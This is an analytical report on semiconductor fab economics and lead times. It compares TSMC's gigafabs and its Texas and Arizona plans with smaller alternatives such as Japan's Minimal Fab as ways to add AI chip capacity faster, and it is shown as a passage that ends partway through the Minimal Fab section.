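# Small modular fabs and alternative fab designs as ways to add chip capacity faster

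## How a chip factory works and why new capacity takes years

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Most processors for artificial intelligence depend on leading-edge manufacturing, the most advanced processes in volume production, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Its largest sites, which it calls gigafabs, each process on the order of 100,000 wafers (300 mm in diameter) a month. Such a site costs tens of billions of dollars and produces its first saleable chips years after the decision to build.

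Engineers have proposed other kinds of factory and built a few. A mini-fab is a complete production line with a small fraction of a gigafab's capacity, using ordinary or near-ordinary wafer sizes. Japan's Minimal Fab is far smaller still, with narrow, enclosed tools that process one half-inch (12.5 mm) wafer at a time. Other designs keep the large wafer but change the building around it or the way the machines print patterns. This report considers these designs as ways to add capacity faster. If a highly automated industry can use far more AI chips than existing plants make, a factory that starts production sooner could be worth more than one that makes each chip cheaply. Whether any alternative design would start sooner depends on which parts of a large fab's schedule it removes, and most of those parts follow from how a single wafer is processed.

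### One wafer's route through the line

A wafer enters the factory as a polished disc of crystalline silicon less than a millimetre thick. Robots load it into a sealed pod with up to 24 others, and overhead vehicles carry the pod from machine to machine. Over the following months, the wafer repeats roughly the same sequence of steps dozens of times.

The loop starts with deposition, in which a machine lays down a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Lithography then prints a circuit pattern. One machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A second projects the image of a photomask (the master plate that carries the pattern for one layer) onto the resist at a quarter of its original size, exposing one rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil of the pattern. In the etching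 step, a plasma removes film through the openings in the stencil. Some loops also include doping, in which an implanter fires atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to change how it conducts. Before the next film is deposited, cleaning machines strip off the old resist and any residue, polishing machines flatten the surface, and inspection machines look for stray particles and check that the new pattern is aligned with the one beneath to within a few nanometres.

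Early loops build the transistors, and later ones add a dozen or more levels of metal wiring above them. Leading-edge fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses 13.5 nm light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. A fab can also use direct write, which draws the pattern straight onto the wafer with a beam and needs no photomask.

A leading-edge process has about 80 patterned layers and well over 1,000 steps. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per layer, so a wafer's cycle time, the time it takes to go through the whole process, is 80 to 120 days, or roughly 11 to 17 weeks. Wafers spend much of that time waiting in pods for busy machines.

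A fab's capacity is separate from its cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to go through the line. Fabs usually measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter the line each month. Multiplying wafer starts by cycle time gives the number of wafers on the floor. A fab with 30,000 starts a month and a cycle time of three and a half months holds about 105,000 part-finished wafers. Halving the cycle time would halve that stock without changing monthly output. It would also let engineers find out sooner whether an adjustment worked, which matters a great deal in a new fab and less in an old one.

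A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Chipmakers name nodes by a length, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, though the length no longer matches any one feature on the chip. The tool set is all the machines that a process requires, and in a large fab it includes many hundreds. Even a line that made one wafer a day would need at least one machine of nearly every type. This is partly why the industry's minimum efficient scale, the smallest capacity at which unit cost stops falling appreciably, is so large.

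### Yield, and why AI chips are a hard product for a new line

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model treats fatal defects as if they fell at random. If a chip has area A and the line leaves D fatal defects per unit of area, then

Y = e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone-sized chip of 1 cm² yields about 90%. AI chips are often close to the largest rectangle a lithography machine can expose. If 8 cm² is typical, an AI chip yields 45% at the same defect density. On a new production line with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the small chip still yields 61%, and a company might be able to sell those chips at a profit. The large chip yields under 2%, or about one defect-free chip from a wafer that has room for 60.

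Actual yields are higher than this, because designers include spare circuits so that faulty ones can be switched off, and because defects tend to cluster. But large chips still have lower yields than small ones. A new factory can be good enough for small chips long before it is good enough for large AI chips, so the "first chips" from an unconventional fab may be a poor guide to how many AI chips it can produce.

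The logic chip is only one part of an AI accelerator, a processor built for training or running AI models and sold with stacked memory in one package. Each stack of this high-bandwidth memory contains eight, twelve or more memory chips, with thousands of vertical connections running through the silicon. Memory makers produce it in their own fabs, using different processes. Advanced packaging then joins the logic chip and the memory stacks side by side, usually on a slab of fine wiring, so that data can move between them fast enough to keep the processor busy. A new logic fab would add no accelerators if the memory and packaging lines had no spare capacity.

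### Where the years go

Lead time is the time between the decision to build capacity and qualified volume output. The ranges below are rough for a large leading-edge fab, and some sites fall outside them.

| Stage | Typical duration | What runs alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, incentives and site work | 6–12 months | Building design, first tool orders |
| Shell | 12–24 months | Tool orders |
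| Cleanroom and utilities | 6–12 months | End of shell work |
| Tool delivery and installation | 12–18 months from order for the scarcest tools, then 6–12 months on site | Order time overlaps with construction |
| Process qualification | 6–9 months | Later tools still arriving |
| Yield ramp | 6–18 months to full volume | Expansion of the tool set |

The stages would take three and a half to seven years if done one after another, not counting order time, which falls within construction. Most projects take three to five years because stages overlap.

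The length of the first stage depends heavily on where the company builds. On its existing campus in Phoenix, Arizona, TSMC scheduled the ground-breaking of its fifth phase for 4 December 2026, less than five months after announcing the commitment on 16 July (EconoTimes, *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output*, 2026). A company building on new land has to arrange water, power, roads and tax terms first.

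The shell of a fab is a large but conventional building, typically with a floor of pumps and pipes under the cleanroom and a floor of fans above it. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2022) lists a three-storey fabrication building of 1.2 million square feet in Taylor, Texas, for an unnamed owner. Work was planned to run from February 2023 to October 2025, which is 33 months and longer than the typical range. The owner estimated the cost at only $300 million. Such estimates are crude, but this one fits a general pattern in which most of the money for a fab "building" goes into the systems inside the shell for filtered air, ultrapure water, process gases, exhaust treatment, and power, which reaches hundreds of megawatts at the biggest plants.

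Once the cleanroom is ready, crews bring in the tools and connect each one to its own power, gas, cooling and vacuum supplies. An EUV machine arrives in pieces and takes months to assemble. A factory therefore starts production long after its building is finished. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive reported earlier in 2026 that TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona fab and planned high-volume production for the second half of 2027, a year or more later.

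Qualification takes a minimum amount of time that adding workers cannot reduce. Engineers run test wafers through the whole process, find out what went wrong, adjust and run again. Two full passes at 14 weeks each, plus a standard 1,000-hour (six-week) life test on the finished chips, take 34 weeks, not counting time for analysis. Companies shorten this by testing small groups of steps separately and by transferring recipes from a fab where the process already works, but some faults appear only after a wafer has gone through every step. During the yield ramp, engineers repeat this testing and adjustment at rising volume, and the defect density D falls as they trace one cause after another.

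### The Texas baseline

TSMC's latest large proposal gives dates and costs for these stages. In November 2026 Texas published the company's application for a tax incentive on a site in Brazos County, south of College Station. GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) describes a $22.6 billion campus on about 3,232 acres for logic chips at 2 nm or more advanced nodes. *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (黃, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports that the application covers one fab. About $14 billion of the total is for machinery and about $8.6 billion is for buildings and other property. Work is to begin in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031.

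Tools therefore take 62% of the money and the building 38%. Samsung's plan for its own fab in Taylor had nearly the same split. Community Impact's *Texas comptroller records show Taylor ISD Chapter 313 agreement* (2021) gives $6 billion for structures and $11 billion for machinery, which puts the tool share at 65%. Industry estimates for leading-edge fabs are often higher, at 70% or more, and the cost of opening a new site may explain some of the difference. The total cost is also in line with other recent figures. Stan's *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (October 2026) puts each Texas fab at $20 billion or more. Terafab AI, the applicant for Elon Musk's planned chip complex in nearby Grimes County, estimated about $23.8 billion for one phase that could make chips on its own.

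Downing (2026) reports in *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* that TSMC budgeted most of the tools for 2030 and that the plans include a mask shop inside the fab. On that schedule, preparing the site and constructing the building would take roughly the first three years, and installing the tools and getting the fab to work would take perhaps a year or a little more.

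The 2031 date is not firm, because TSMC has not decided to build. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) reports that Arizona remains a serious alternative and that TSMC calls the tax relief essential to its choice. The state comptroller has recommended the application, and KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) lists the school district's public hearing for 10 December. The governor and the district must both approve any tax agreement before it can take effect. GeekRadar reports that the state estimates the tax saving at $354.1 million over 20 years, which is less than 2% of the project's cost. The schedule in the tax application also may not be the fastest that TSMC could manage. TSMC may be pacing the fab to the demand it expects, and the proposed tax limit would not start until 2032.

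TSMC built its first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, faster than the Texas plan. It broke ground in April 2022, opened the building in February 2024 and began volume production that December, 32 months after the start. Kumamoto makes chips at 12 nm and older nodes, without EUV, on processes that TSMC had run for years, so its schedule doesn't show that a 2 nm fab could be built as quickly. It is fairer to compare only the buildings, which took 22 months in Kumamoto and would take about three years under the Texas plan. Some of the Texas lead time seems to come from choice, local conditions or both.

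Samsung planned to build a leading-edge fab in Taylor in under three years, breaking ground in the first quarter of 2022 and starting operations by the end of 2024, according to Community Impact's *Letter from comptroller shows state support for Samsung semiconductor facility location* (2021). Samsung missed that date. A fair baseline for an alternative design to beat is therefore about four years from ground-breaking for a new leading-edge site. For an older process, the baseline is somewhat under three years, which a well-run project has achieved.

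### Four ways to be faster

The most obvious way to save time is to build less, and a small line needs a small building. With local clean control, which keeps only the sealed space around the wafer clean instead of the whole room, the line might fit into an ordinary industrial hall, and a manufacturer could assemble parts of it elsewhere and truck them in. On the Texas figures, this could save part of the $8.6 billion and part of the first three years. But a design that eliminated the building and changed nothing else would still need its tools, qualification and ramp, which together take well over a year.

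A design could also need fewer scarce tools. Direct write removes the need for photomasks and possibly for the most expensive lithography machines, and several start-ups want to replace ASML's light source or its whole approach. These substitutes help only if they print fine enough patterns at a useful rate and their makers can build them in quantity sooner than ASML can add machines.

Faster learning cycles would shorten qualification and ramp, the stages that extra money shortens least. In single-wafer processing, a fab processes wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches, so they spend less time waiting. If a line's cycle time fell from 14 weeks to two, it would have 26 complete passes a year in which to find mistakes, instead of fewer than four.

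Of the four, easier copying takes the longest to help but could end up helping the most. Adding capacity by copying a small unit many times, instead of building a larger one, is called numbering up. The first unit may take as long to get right as any other new process. If the hundredth is identical to the first, it should need little more than delivery and a check, and a factory could make such units the way other factories make machine tools. It is uncertain whether chip lines can be copied that exactly, because two tools of the same model seldom behave in quite the same way.

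The following sections test these four possibilities. Speed alone is not enough to judge them by, because a small line that opens early can still have lower capital productivity (yearly output per dollar of plant and equipment) than a gigafab, and money spent on the small line is not available for the gigafab.

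## The case for very large fabs

The companies that make most of the world's leading-edge logic and memory chips add capacity by building very large sites and then extending them. These companies, most of their equipment suppliers and most economists who study the industry believe that a large site makes each wafer more cheaply than a small one and delivers a given amount of new output sooner. Much more published evidence supports the first claim than the second.

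TSMC calls a plant with about 10,000 wafer starts a month a mini-fab and one with about 25,000 a mega-fab, according to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025). TSMC's gigafabs are much larger. In its presentations, TSMC rates gigafabs as having low operating costs, high flexibility and short cycle times. It gives mini-fabs the opposite ratings and mega-fabs a "medium" on every measure. TSMC is not a neutral judge, since it is promoting its largest plants, but there are sound reasons to expect roughly this pattern.

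### Tools come in whole units

A fab has to buy whole machines, so a line that is too small leaves some of them partly idle. The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* illustrates this with an imaginary line that sands, paints and dries wafers. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. The smallest line that keeps every machine busy has 14 sanders, 21 painters and 6 dryers, and it makes 42 wafers an hour.

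In a real fab, each wafer also visits the same kind of tool many times. If S is the number of wafer starts a month, p the passes each wafer makes through a tool type, r the wafers that one tool handles an hour and h its working hours a month, the line needs

N = S × p ÷ (r × h) tools, rounded up

The table applies this to four tool types. The speeds, passes and prices are illustrative round numbers. Each tool can run 500 hours a month, which an old trade article in Semiconductor Digest assumes for a well-run plant. The percentages are utilisation, the share of those hours in which the tools have wafers to process.

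| Tool | Wafers an hour | Passes per wafer | Price each | 2,000 starts a month | 10,000 starts | 50,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 120 | 20 | $200 million | 1 (67%) | 4 (83%) | 17 (98%) |
| Etcher | 30 | 25 | $8 million | 4 (83%) | 17 (98%) | 84 (99%) |
| Implanter | 180 | 8 | $6 million | 1 (18%) | 1 (89%) | 5 (89%) |
| Furnace | 90 | 2 | $4 million | 1 (9%) | 1 (44%) | 3 (74%) |
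| Total price | | | | $242 million | $946 million | $4,114 million |

Dividing the total price by five years of output gives the capital cost per wafer. Five years is the usual accounting life for fab equipment and the default in the cost model that *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited* (Jones, 2021) describes.

| Tool set | 2,000 starts a month | 10,000 starts | 50,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four types above | $2,017 | $1,577 | $1,371 |
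| With 60 more types like the implanter | $5,017 | $2,177 | $1,971 |
| The same, with at least two of every type | $9,767 | $2,793 | $1,971 |

With only four types of tool, the cost per wafer is 47% higher on the smallest line than on the largest. The gap is modest because the scanner accounts for most of the cost and even the small line uses it fairly well. But a fab has far more than four types of tool. *Economy of Scale Effects for Large Wafer Fabs* (Rose, 2006) uses two model factories, with 83 and 104 groups of interchangeable tools. Adding 60 more types, most of them nearly idle at 2,000 starts, raises the small line's cost per wafer to two and a half times the largest line's. At 10,000 starts, the cost is only 10% higher than the largest line's. Having to buy tools in whole units is therefore a serious problem for a very small line using standard tools, but a much smaller one for a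 plant of the size TSMC calls a mini-fab.

### Spare machines and shorter queues

The last row of the second table allows for breakdowns by including at least two of every tool. When one scanner stops, a fab with 17 loses about 6% of its lithography capacity, while a fab with only one stops entirely unless it has bought a spare. With these duplicates included, the capital cost per wafer at 2,000 starts is five times the cost at 50,000, and even at 10,000 starts it is 42% higher than at 50,000.

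The Chip Insider's *Megafabs* (2008) describes the same advantage from a manager's point of view. Most fabs begin to lose efficiency above 93% utilisation, so a plant with 100,000 wafer starts a month has 7,000 starts of slack to absorb a breakdown or an urgent order, while a plant with 2,000 has 140.

Duplicate tools also shorten queues. If wafers arrive at random and processing times vary at random, wafers wait an average of u ÷ (1 − u) processing times for a tool that is busy a fraction u of the time. At 85% utilisation, that is 5.7 processing times. If two tools share one queue and each is still busy 85% of the time, the average wait falls to u² ÷ (1 − u²), or 2.6 processing times. With eight tools, it falls to about half a processing time.

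Rose tested how far this applies to a whole factory by simulating six years of production in the two model fabs. At 85% utilisation, the average cycle time in the first was 27.1 days. Doubling both the workload and the number of tools in every group cut this to 17.8 days, and multiplying both by eight cut it to 14.6. In the second fab, the same changes cut it from 24.7 days to 18.3 and 14.4. Most of the gain came from the first doubling. The models use data from 1995 and have at most 355 steps, so the number of days is a poor guide to a leading-edge process, but the mechanism still applies. A small fab can get the same short queues by running its tools less of the time, but then it pays for more idle equipment.

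### What a large site shares

One large plant for ultrapure water, waste treatment or backup power costs less than several small ones, and a chemical supplier may build next door to a large enough customer. These savings are limited. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* puts utilities and construction each at 10–15% of the lifetime cost per wafer in a 28 nm fab making 400,000 wafers a year. If a larger site halved both costs, a wafer would cost 10–15% less.

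A large site can also more easily make full use of its laboratories and specialists. A fab needs electron microscopes for finding faults and engineers who understand each type of tool, whether it has two of that tool or 80. Jones puts production workers' wages at 0.1% of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan. Further automation on the factory floor would therefore do little to change how large and small fabs compare, though automating engineers' work could do more.

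Process research is the largest shared cost for a newcomer. Suppose a company spends $5 billion developing a process and uses it for five years. A fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month would make 6 million wafers in that time, and the research would add about $830 to the cost of each. At a fab with 2,000 starts a month, it would add over $40,000. But this saving depends on the company's total output rather than the size of each fab, so a company that ran the same process in 50 small fabs would spread the research just as widely. A small company could also license a process from a bigger one.

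All these savings disappear if the fab isn't full. American Affairs estimates that a gigafab could make roughly 262 million Intel processors a year, more than the 190–230 million that Intel probably sold in 2023. Contract manufacturers, known as foundries, fill their fabs by pooling orders. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a 2025 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that pooling let them keep expensive tools busier than a company making only its own chips could. If demand for AI chips runs far ahead of supply, filling a fab will not be difficult.

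### Why large sites might also be faster

Much of a fab's lead time does not depend on its size. Test passes and life tests take as many weeks on a line that will start 2,000 wafers a month as on one that will start 50,000, so the larger fab gets more output for the same wait.

Construction time doesn't seem to grow in proportion to size either. A more recent article in Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs. One very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months to build, while fabs in the United States take 38 months from permitting and design to the start of production. The two periods may not cover exactly the same stages, but the Taiwanese example suggests that size alone doesn't explain slow construction.

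A company can skip some of the stages by expanding an existing site. If it has a cleanroom with empty space, a working process and trained staff, it can add output by installing more tools. One reason for building megafabs (80,000 or more wafer starts a month), according to The Chip Insider, is that the owner can respond to demand this way without starting a new factory. Another building on the same campus is also quicker to begin, as with TSMC's fifth phase in Phoenix.

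The argument is stronger when tools are scarce. In the worked example, a fab with 50,000 starts needs 17 EUV scanners. Twenty-five lines with 2,000 starts each would have the same output but need 25 scanners, or 50 if each line kept a spare. If ASML's deliveries limit how fast the industry can grow, splitting production into very small EUV lines would reduce the industry's total output. An idle implanter wastes money but doesn't limit the industry's output in the same way, because suppliers could probably make more fairly quickly.

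A large fab can also quickly make up for a small line's head start. Suppose a line with 2,000 wafer starts a month opens at full output after 20 months, while a fab with capacity for 40,000 opens after 40 months and ramps up steadily over the following year. The large fab's total output passes the small line's less than six months after the large fab opens. Competing with it would require about 20 small lines built at nearly the same time.

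### How steeply cost falls with size

Chemical engineers estimate the cost C of a plant with capacity Q from the known cost C₀ of a similar plant with capacity Q₀:

C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^n

For chemical plants, the exponent n is often about 0.6, hence the name "six-tenths rule". Doubling capacity then raises total cost by 52% and lowers the cost per unit of capacity by 24%. This is mostly because the steel in a tank grows with its surface area, while the contents grow with its volume. Fabs add capacity mainly by buying more tools of the same size, so their exponent should be closer to 1, the value at which building larger no longer lowers the cost per unit of capacity.

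The available cost curves fit this. Scotten Jones, president of the consultancy IC Knowledge, modelled the cost of a flash memory wafer at different fab sizes, and The Memory Guy published the curve. A wafer costs 50% more in a fab that makes 8,000 wafers a month than in one that makes a million, 5% more at 70,000 a month and 1% more at 250,000. These figures imply an exponent of about 0.84 between 8,000 and 70,000 wafers a month, and about 0.97 between 70,000 and 250,000. The modelled costs cover the whole wafer, including materials, and depreciation is only about half of the total for flash.

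Jones's estimate for TSMC in Arizona shows an even weaker effect of scale. He compared a 5 nm fab making 20,000 wafers a month with Taiwanese fabs that make 80,000 each and stand side by side. The smaller scale added 10% to the cost of a wafer, which implies an exponent of about 0.93, and the location added another 7%. A year earlier he had put the scale penalty at only 3.8%. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* later used an updated version of his model and found that a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan, including the effects of both scale and location. All of these numbers come from one family of models, so they aren't independent evidence. But they suggest that a leading-edge fab with a fifth of a gigafab's capacity can come fairly close to a gigafab's cost per wafer.

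No single exponent describes how equipment cost scales with capacity across both very small and large fabs. In the worked example with spare tools, going from 2,000 to 10,000 starts raises equipment cost by only 43%, an exponent of 0.22, because a 2,000-start line already needs most of the tool set that a 10,000-start line needs. Between 10,000 and 50,000 starts, the exponent is 0.78. Extrapolating from large fabs would therefore greatly underestimate the equipment cost of a very small one, at least if it used standard tools.

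### How the efficient size rose

Fabs were once small without any obvious disadvantage. In 1987 Pozdena, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, fitted the formula Q = a × L^b × K^c to data on 386 American and Japanese production lines, where Q is output, L the number of employees and K the value of the equipment. If b and c add up to more than 1, larger lines get more output from each unit of input. They added up to 0.89, which was not statistically different from 1, so Pozdena found no economies of scale at the level of the line. But he measured output as the area of silicon entering the line, so he would have missed any advantage that large lines had in yield.

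Most later figures are rules of thumb or reflect company practice. Their sources include a mid-2010s blog post by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and the policy brief *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022).

| Date | Type of fab | Wafer starts a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Lines of all kinds | No minimum found; two-thirds of lines had about 6,500–18,600 | Statistical estimate (Pozdena) |
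| Mid-2010s | 300 mm fabs in general | About 50,000 | Rule of thumb (Cadence) |
| Undated | DRAM memory | 60,000 | Balance of tool capacities (The Memory Guy) |
| Undated | Flash memory | 100,000 or more | Balance of tool capacities (The Memory Guy) |
| 2022 | DRAM, then-upcoming generations | 100,000 | Analyst's judgement (Hunt) |
| 2022 | Logic, 5 nm to 2 nm | 35,000 | Size assumed for costing one fab (Hunt) |
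| 2025 | Logic at TSMC's largest sites | Over 100,000 | TSMC's own size class (American Affairs) |

The estimates trend upward, but they don't measure the same thing. The two for logic fabs differ by a factor of three, and neither is a measured minimum. The minimum also depends on how much extra cost counts as appreciable. On the IC Knowledge curve, a 5% limit gives 70,000 wafers a month and a 1% limit gives 250,000. American Affairs notes that hard numbers on foundry costs are scarce. It also reports that TSMC raised its threshold for a gigafab from 80,000 wafer starts in 2006 to over 100,000, and links the change to more expensive equipment.

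Actual fabs grew too. Franssila's lecture slides, *Economics of microfabrication*, give a typical size of 1,000 wafer starts a month in 1970, 10,000 in 1990 and 100,000 in 2020. American fabs that opened between 2010 and 2020 were smaller, averaging about 40,000, according to *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), which assumed 75,000 for the following decade.

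### Rock's law

Rock's law holds that the cost of building a fab doubles about every four years. The economics blog Conversable Economist traces it to Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, who credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. Franssila's cost figures fit it closely over the long run. A fab cost $0.2 million in 1957 and $6 billion in 2017, which is about 15 doublings in 60 years. The pace varied, with costs doubling every three years from 1977 to 1997 but only about every eight years from 1997 to 2017.

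Fab costs rose partly because chipmakers built bigger fabs. Chip History's *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?* cites a Toshiba flash memory plant that cost $8.5 billion but could start 240,000 wafers a month. That is about $3.5 billion per 100,000 monthly wafer starts, the same as chipmakers had been spending for a decade. According to the same source, depreciation per wafer had been flat for 20 years.

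At the leading edge this is no longer true. Hunt estimates that a logic fab with 35,000 starts a month costs $20 billion at 5 nm, $24 billion at 3 nm and $32 billion at 2 nm, an increase of 60%. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* puts the capital cost of 50,000 starts at about $16 billion for TSMC's 5 nm generation and $28–30 billion for its 2 nm generation and the one after. The two estimates differ widely in level, but in both the cost of the same capacity rises steeply. The minimum cost of a production line rises too, because a fab that needs the newest type of EUV scanner has to buy at least one, and ICLE reports a price of over $400 million each.

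### Profitable small fabs, and large fabs built in pieces

Many small fabs still operate. I-Connect007's *Where is the Semiconductor Manufacturing Sweet Spot?* reports that more than 150 fabs were using 200 mm wafers in 2016, compared with just over 100 using 300 mm wafers. Companies were planning or building another 19. Many of these plants make sensors, power devices and analogue chips, which don't need the smallest transistors and often sell in modest volumes. Their tools are also much cheaper. *Nanomodular Electronics* (Filler and Reinhardt, 2023) estimates that a new 180 nm fab costs about $100 million, a hundredth of its figure for 5 nm. So a small fab can make money when its tools are cheap and its customers don't need leading-edge chips, but most AI accelerators are leading-edge chips that require expensive tools.

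Good management can matter as much as scale. The blog Isegoria quotes an article by Clayton Christensen and co-authors about a struggling fab that cut its cost per wafer by 12% and its cycle time by 67% in seven months, without new equipment. That saving is larger than the full cost penalty Jones attributes to scale in Arizona, but a gigafab can also improve its management.

The whole-unit argument depends partly on what toolmakers choose to sell. The older Semiconductor Digest article points out that a fab starting 10,000 wafers a month needs a tool that handles only 20 wafers an hour for a single step, if the tool runs 500 hours a month. Suppliers could in principle make slower, modular tools for small fabs, but this would help only if a tool at half the speed cost about half as much. That seems unlikely for an EUV scanner, given its elaborate light source and mirrors.

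Large sites are also made up of smaller phases. In 2021, TSMC was making 5 nm chips in three phases at its Fab 18 in Taiwan. Jones, writing that year, believed that each phase was running about 40,000 wafers a month and would grow to 80,000. TSMC planned smaller phases in Arizona. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* put the first at 20,000 wafer starts a month and the second at about 30,000, for a total of half a gigafab. According to TrendForce (2025), Intel's Fab 52, also in Arizona, has about the same capacity as those two phases combined.

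A gigafab is therefore already built by numbering up, in units of 20,000 to 80,000 wafer starts, and the first unit can produce chips for sale while crews build the next. Savings from fully used tools, spares and short queues arise mostly within a unit. Savings from water plants, laboratories and engineers arise across the site, so several smaller units on one campus could share them too. On cost grounds, the case against units of 10,000 or 20,000 starts on a shared site is fairly weak, while the case against isolated lines of 2,000 starts with standard leading-edge tools is strong.

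### Cost and time

None of the cost curves measures how long a fab takes to build. They describe finished plants at a steady rate of output, so the IC Knowledge curve would look the same whether the fab with 8,000 wafers a month took one year to open or six. The sizes that companies chose don't show which size is fastest to build either, because companies chose them to make wafers cheap over a long working life. Chipmakers commit money years before they know demand, and their main fear is an expensive plant standing half empty. A company that was sure of selling every accelerator it could make might accept a much higher cost per wafer to open a year earlier.

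Rose's simulations measure only the time wafers spend in a working line. A saving of 10 or 12 days per pass is small compared with the three to five years that most leading-edge projects take. The savings add up over repeated passes during qualification and the yield ramp, but a new fab has few wafers in it at that stage, so its queues should be short whatever its size.

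## The case for very small fabs: Minimal Fab and container-sized lines

The case against very small lines is based on standard tools. Shiro Hara, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), proposed shrinking the tools as well. His Minimal Fab processes wafers about the size of a shirt button, so each tool can be small and cheap, and a company can own a complete line for a tiny fraction of the price of a conventional fab.

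### Half the market, badly served

Hara's argument in *Ultra-Small Semiconductor Industrial System* (2020) begins with customers who need few chips. Chipmakers, Hara writes, spent half a century printing smaller features every three years and moving to larger wafers about every ten. After 2000, the cost of keeping this up drove many companies out. The survivors concentrated on devices that sell in huge numbers, and by about 2010 it had become hard to make a business out of devices that customers need only in small quantities.

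Proponents think this neglected demand is very large. Suzuki (2017), in *Development of Thermal Processing Tool for Minimal Fab*, puts products made in many varieties and low volumes at about half the chip market by value, or ¥10 trillion. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave a similar share of world demand in a 2015 review of its Minimal Fab project. The share depends heavily on the cutoff between small and large volumes, and much of this demand could be for volumes too large for a line as small as Hara's.

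Hara also argues that large fabs waste most of what they spend. Presenting his team's research at a seminar covered by the Russian trade journal Nanoindustry, he said that megafabs operate only 10–50% of the time, that at most 10% of their spending is useful, and that up to 90% of the cost of designing a chip goes on correcting errors. He also said that the smallest economical batch had risen from about 10,000 devices to 100,000, while Minimal Fab could make a batch of 100 economically. In his 2018 slides, Hara blames this waste on the growth of factories and proposes smaller ones as the solution. The operating-time figure can't be right for a full foundry, which keeps its tools far busier, but it may be closer for lines that keep switching between products.

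The central claim for Minimal Fab is that a complete line needs far less investment than a megafab. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) sets a target of one-thousandth of the cost. In Suzuki's figures, that means ¥500 million instead of ¥500 billion. Hara writes that the wafer's area also falls about a thousandfold, so investment per unit of area stays the same. He doesn't claim that this makes silicon cheaper, but says the important thing is being able to have one complete line for so little money.

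A 300 mm wafer actually has 576 times the area of a 12.5 mm wafer (707 cm² versus 1.23 cm²). A bigger difficulty is that output also depends on how many wafers a line processes, so investment per unit of output stays constant only if the small line processes roughly as many wafers an hour as the large one.

### How the system works

Every Minimal Fab tool is 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high. The frame, touch screen, controller and wafer loader are standard, so a supplier develops only the processing part. A sealed container called a shuttle holds one wafer in nitrogen. An operator docks the shuttle on a tool, chooses a recipe and presses a button. The tool draws the wafer in, processes it and puts it back, and then a person or a robot carries the shuttle to the next tool. The wafer is never exposed to room air, so the tools can stand in an ordinary room. Hara estimates that 200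 tools fit in a space 20 metres square.

The tools need only 100-volt power, compressed air, nitrogen and some ventilation. Chemicals and process gases come in cartridges inside the cabinet, so there is very little to connect. The oxidation furnace, for example, can run for 72 hours on a one-litre oxygen cylinder. Suzuki reports that exhibitors could set up a line at a trade show in half a day and make transistors on it. Installation takes months at a large fab, so this is strong evidence that small, self-contained tools can shorten it. It is weaker evidence that they can shorten qualification, because the exhibitors were making simple transistors with recipes that already worked.

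The lithography system projects the pattern onto the resist with an array of tiny mirrors, similar to the one in a digital projector, instead of a photomask. Coating, exposing and developing a wafer takes about 15 minutes. If one layer comes out slightly the wrong size, an engineer can adjust the drawing for the next layer and continue with the same wafer. The system prints features down to about 500 nm. Nanoindustry reported plans to reach 350 nm with mirrors and 100 nm with an electron beam.

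Such a small wafer also changes the physics of some steps. A 300 mm plasma tool's chamber is only about twice as wide as the wafer, so the plasma reacts with both the walls and the silicon. A Minimal Fab chamber is about eight times as wide as its wafer, and Hara argues that engineers can largely ignore the walls. Most of the plasma power supplies deliver 50 watts or less, low enough for a university laboratory to design its own.

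Heat treatment benefits less, because growing an oxide layer takes as long for one wafer as for a batch of 50. A conventional furnace has to warm and cool slowly, since a large wafer develops crystal defects if it heats unevenly. Suzuki's team at Koyo Thermo Systems could move the tiny wafer straight into a hot furnace, which cut the time spent on everything except the treatment itself to 10 minutes, about a tenth of the usual figure. The whole run in Suzuki's example still takes about an hour, while Minimal Fab's target is one minute per process. Suzuki calls the furnace a bottleneck and was developing steam and high-pressure versions to speed it up.

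### From idea to product

Hara developed the sealed wafer transport in the 1990s. He told Nanoindustry that he was trying to close the gap between research and production, which he blamed mainly on the huge investment needed to put a new process to use. AIST gave him ¥300 million in 2004, and he proposed the full system in 2008. METI spent ¥3.849 billion on a three-year project that began in 2012. By April 2016, according to Suzuki, about 130 companies and organisations had joined the research consortium, and 23 companies were working with AIST on tools and processes.

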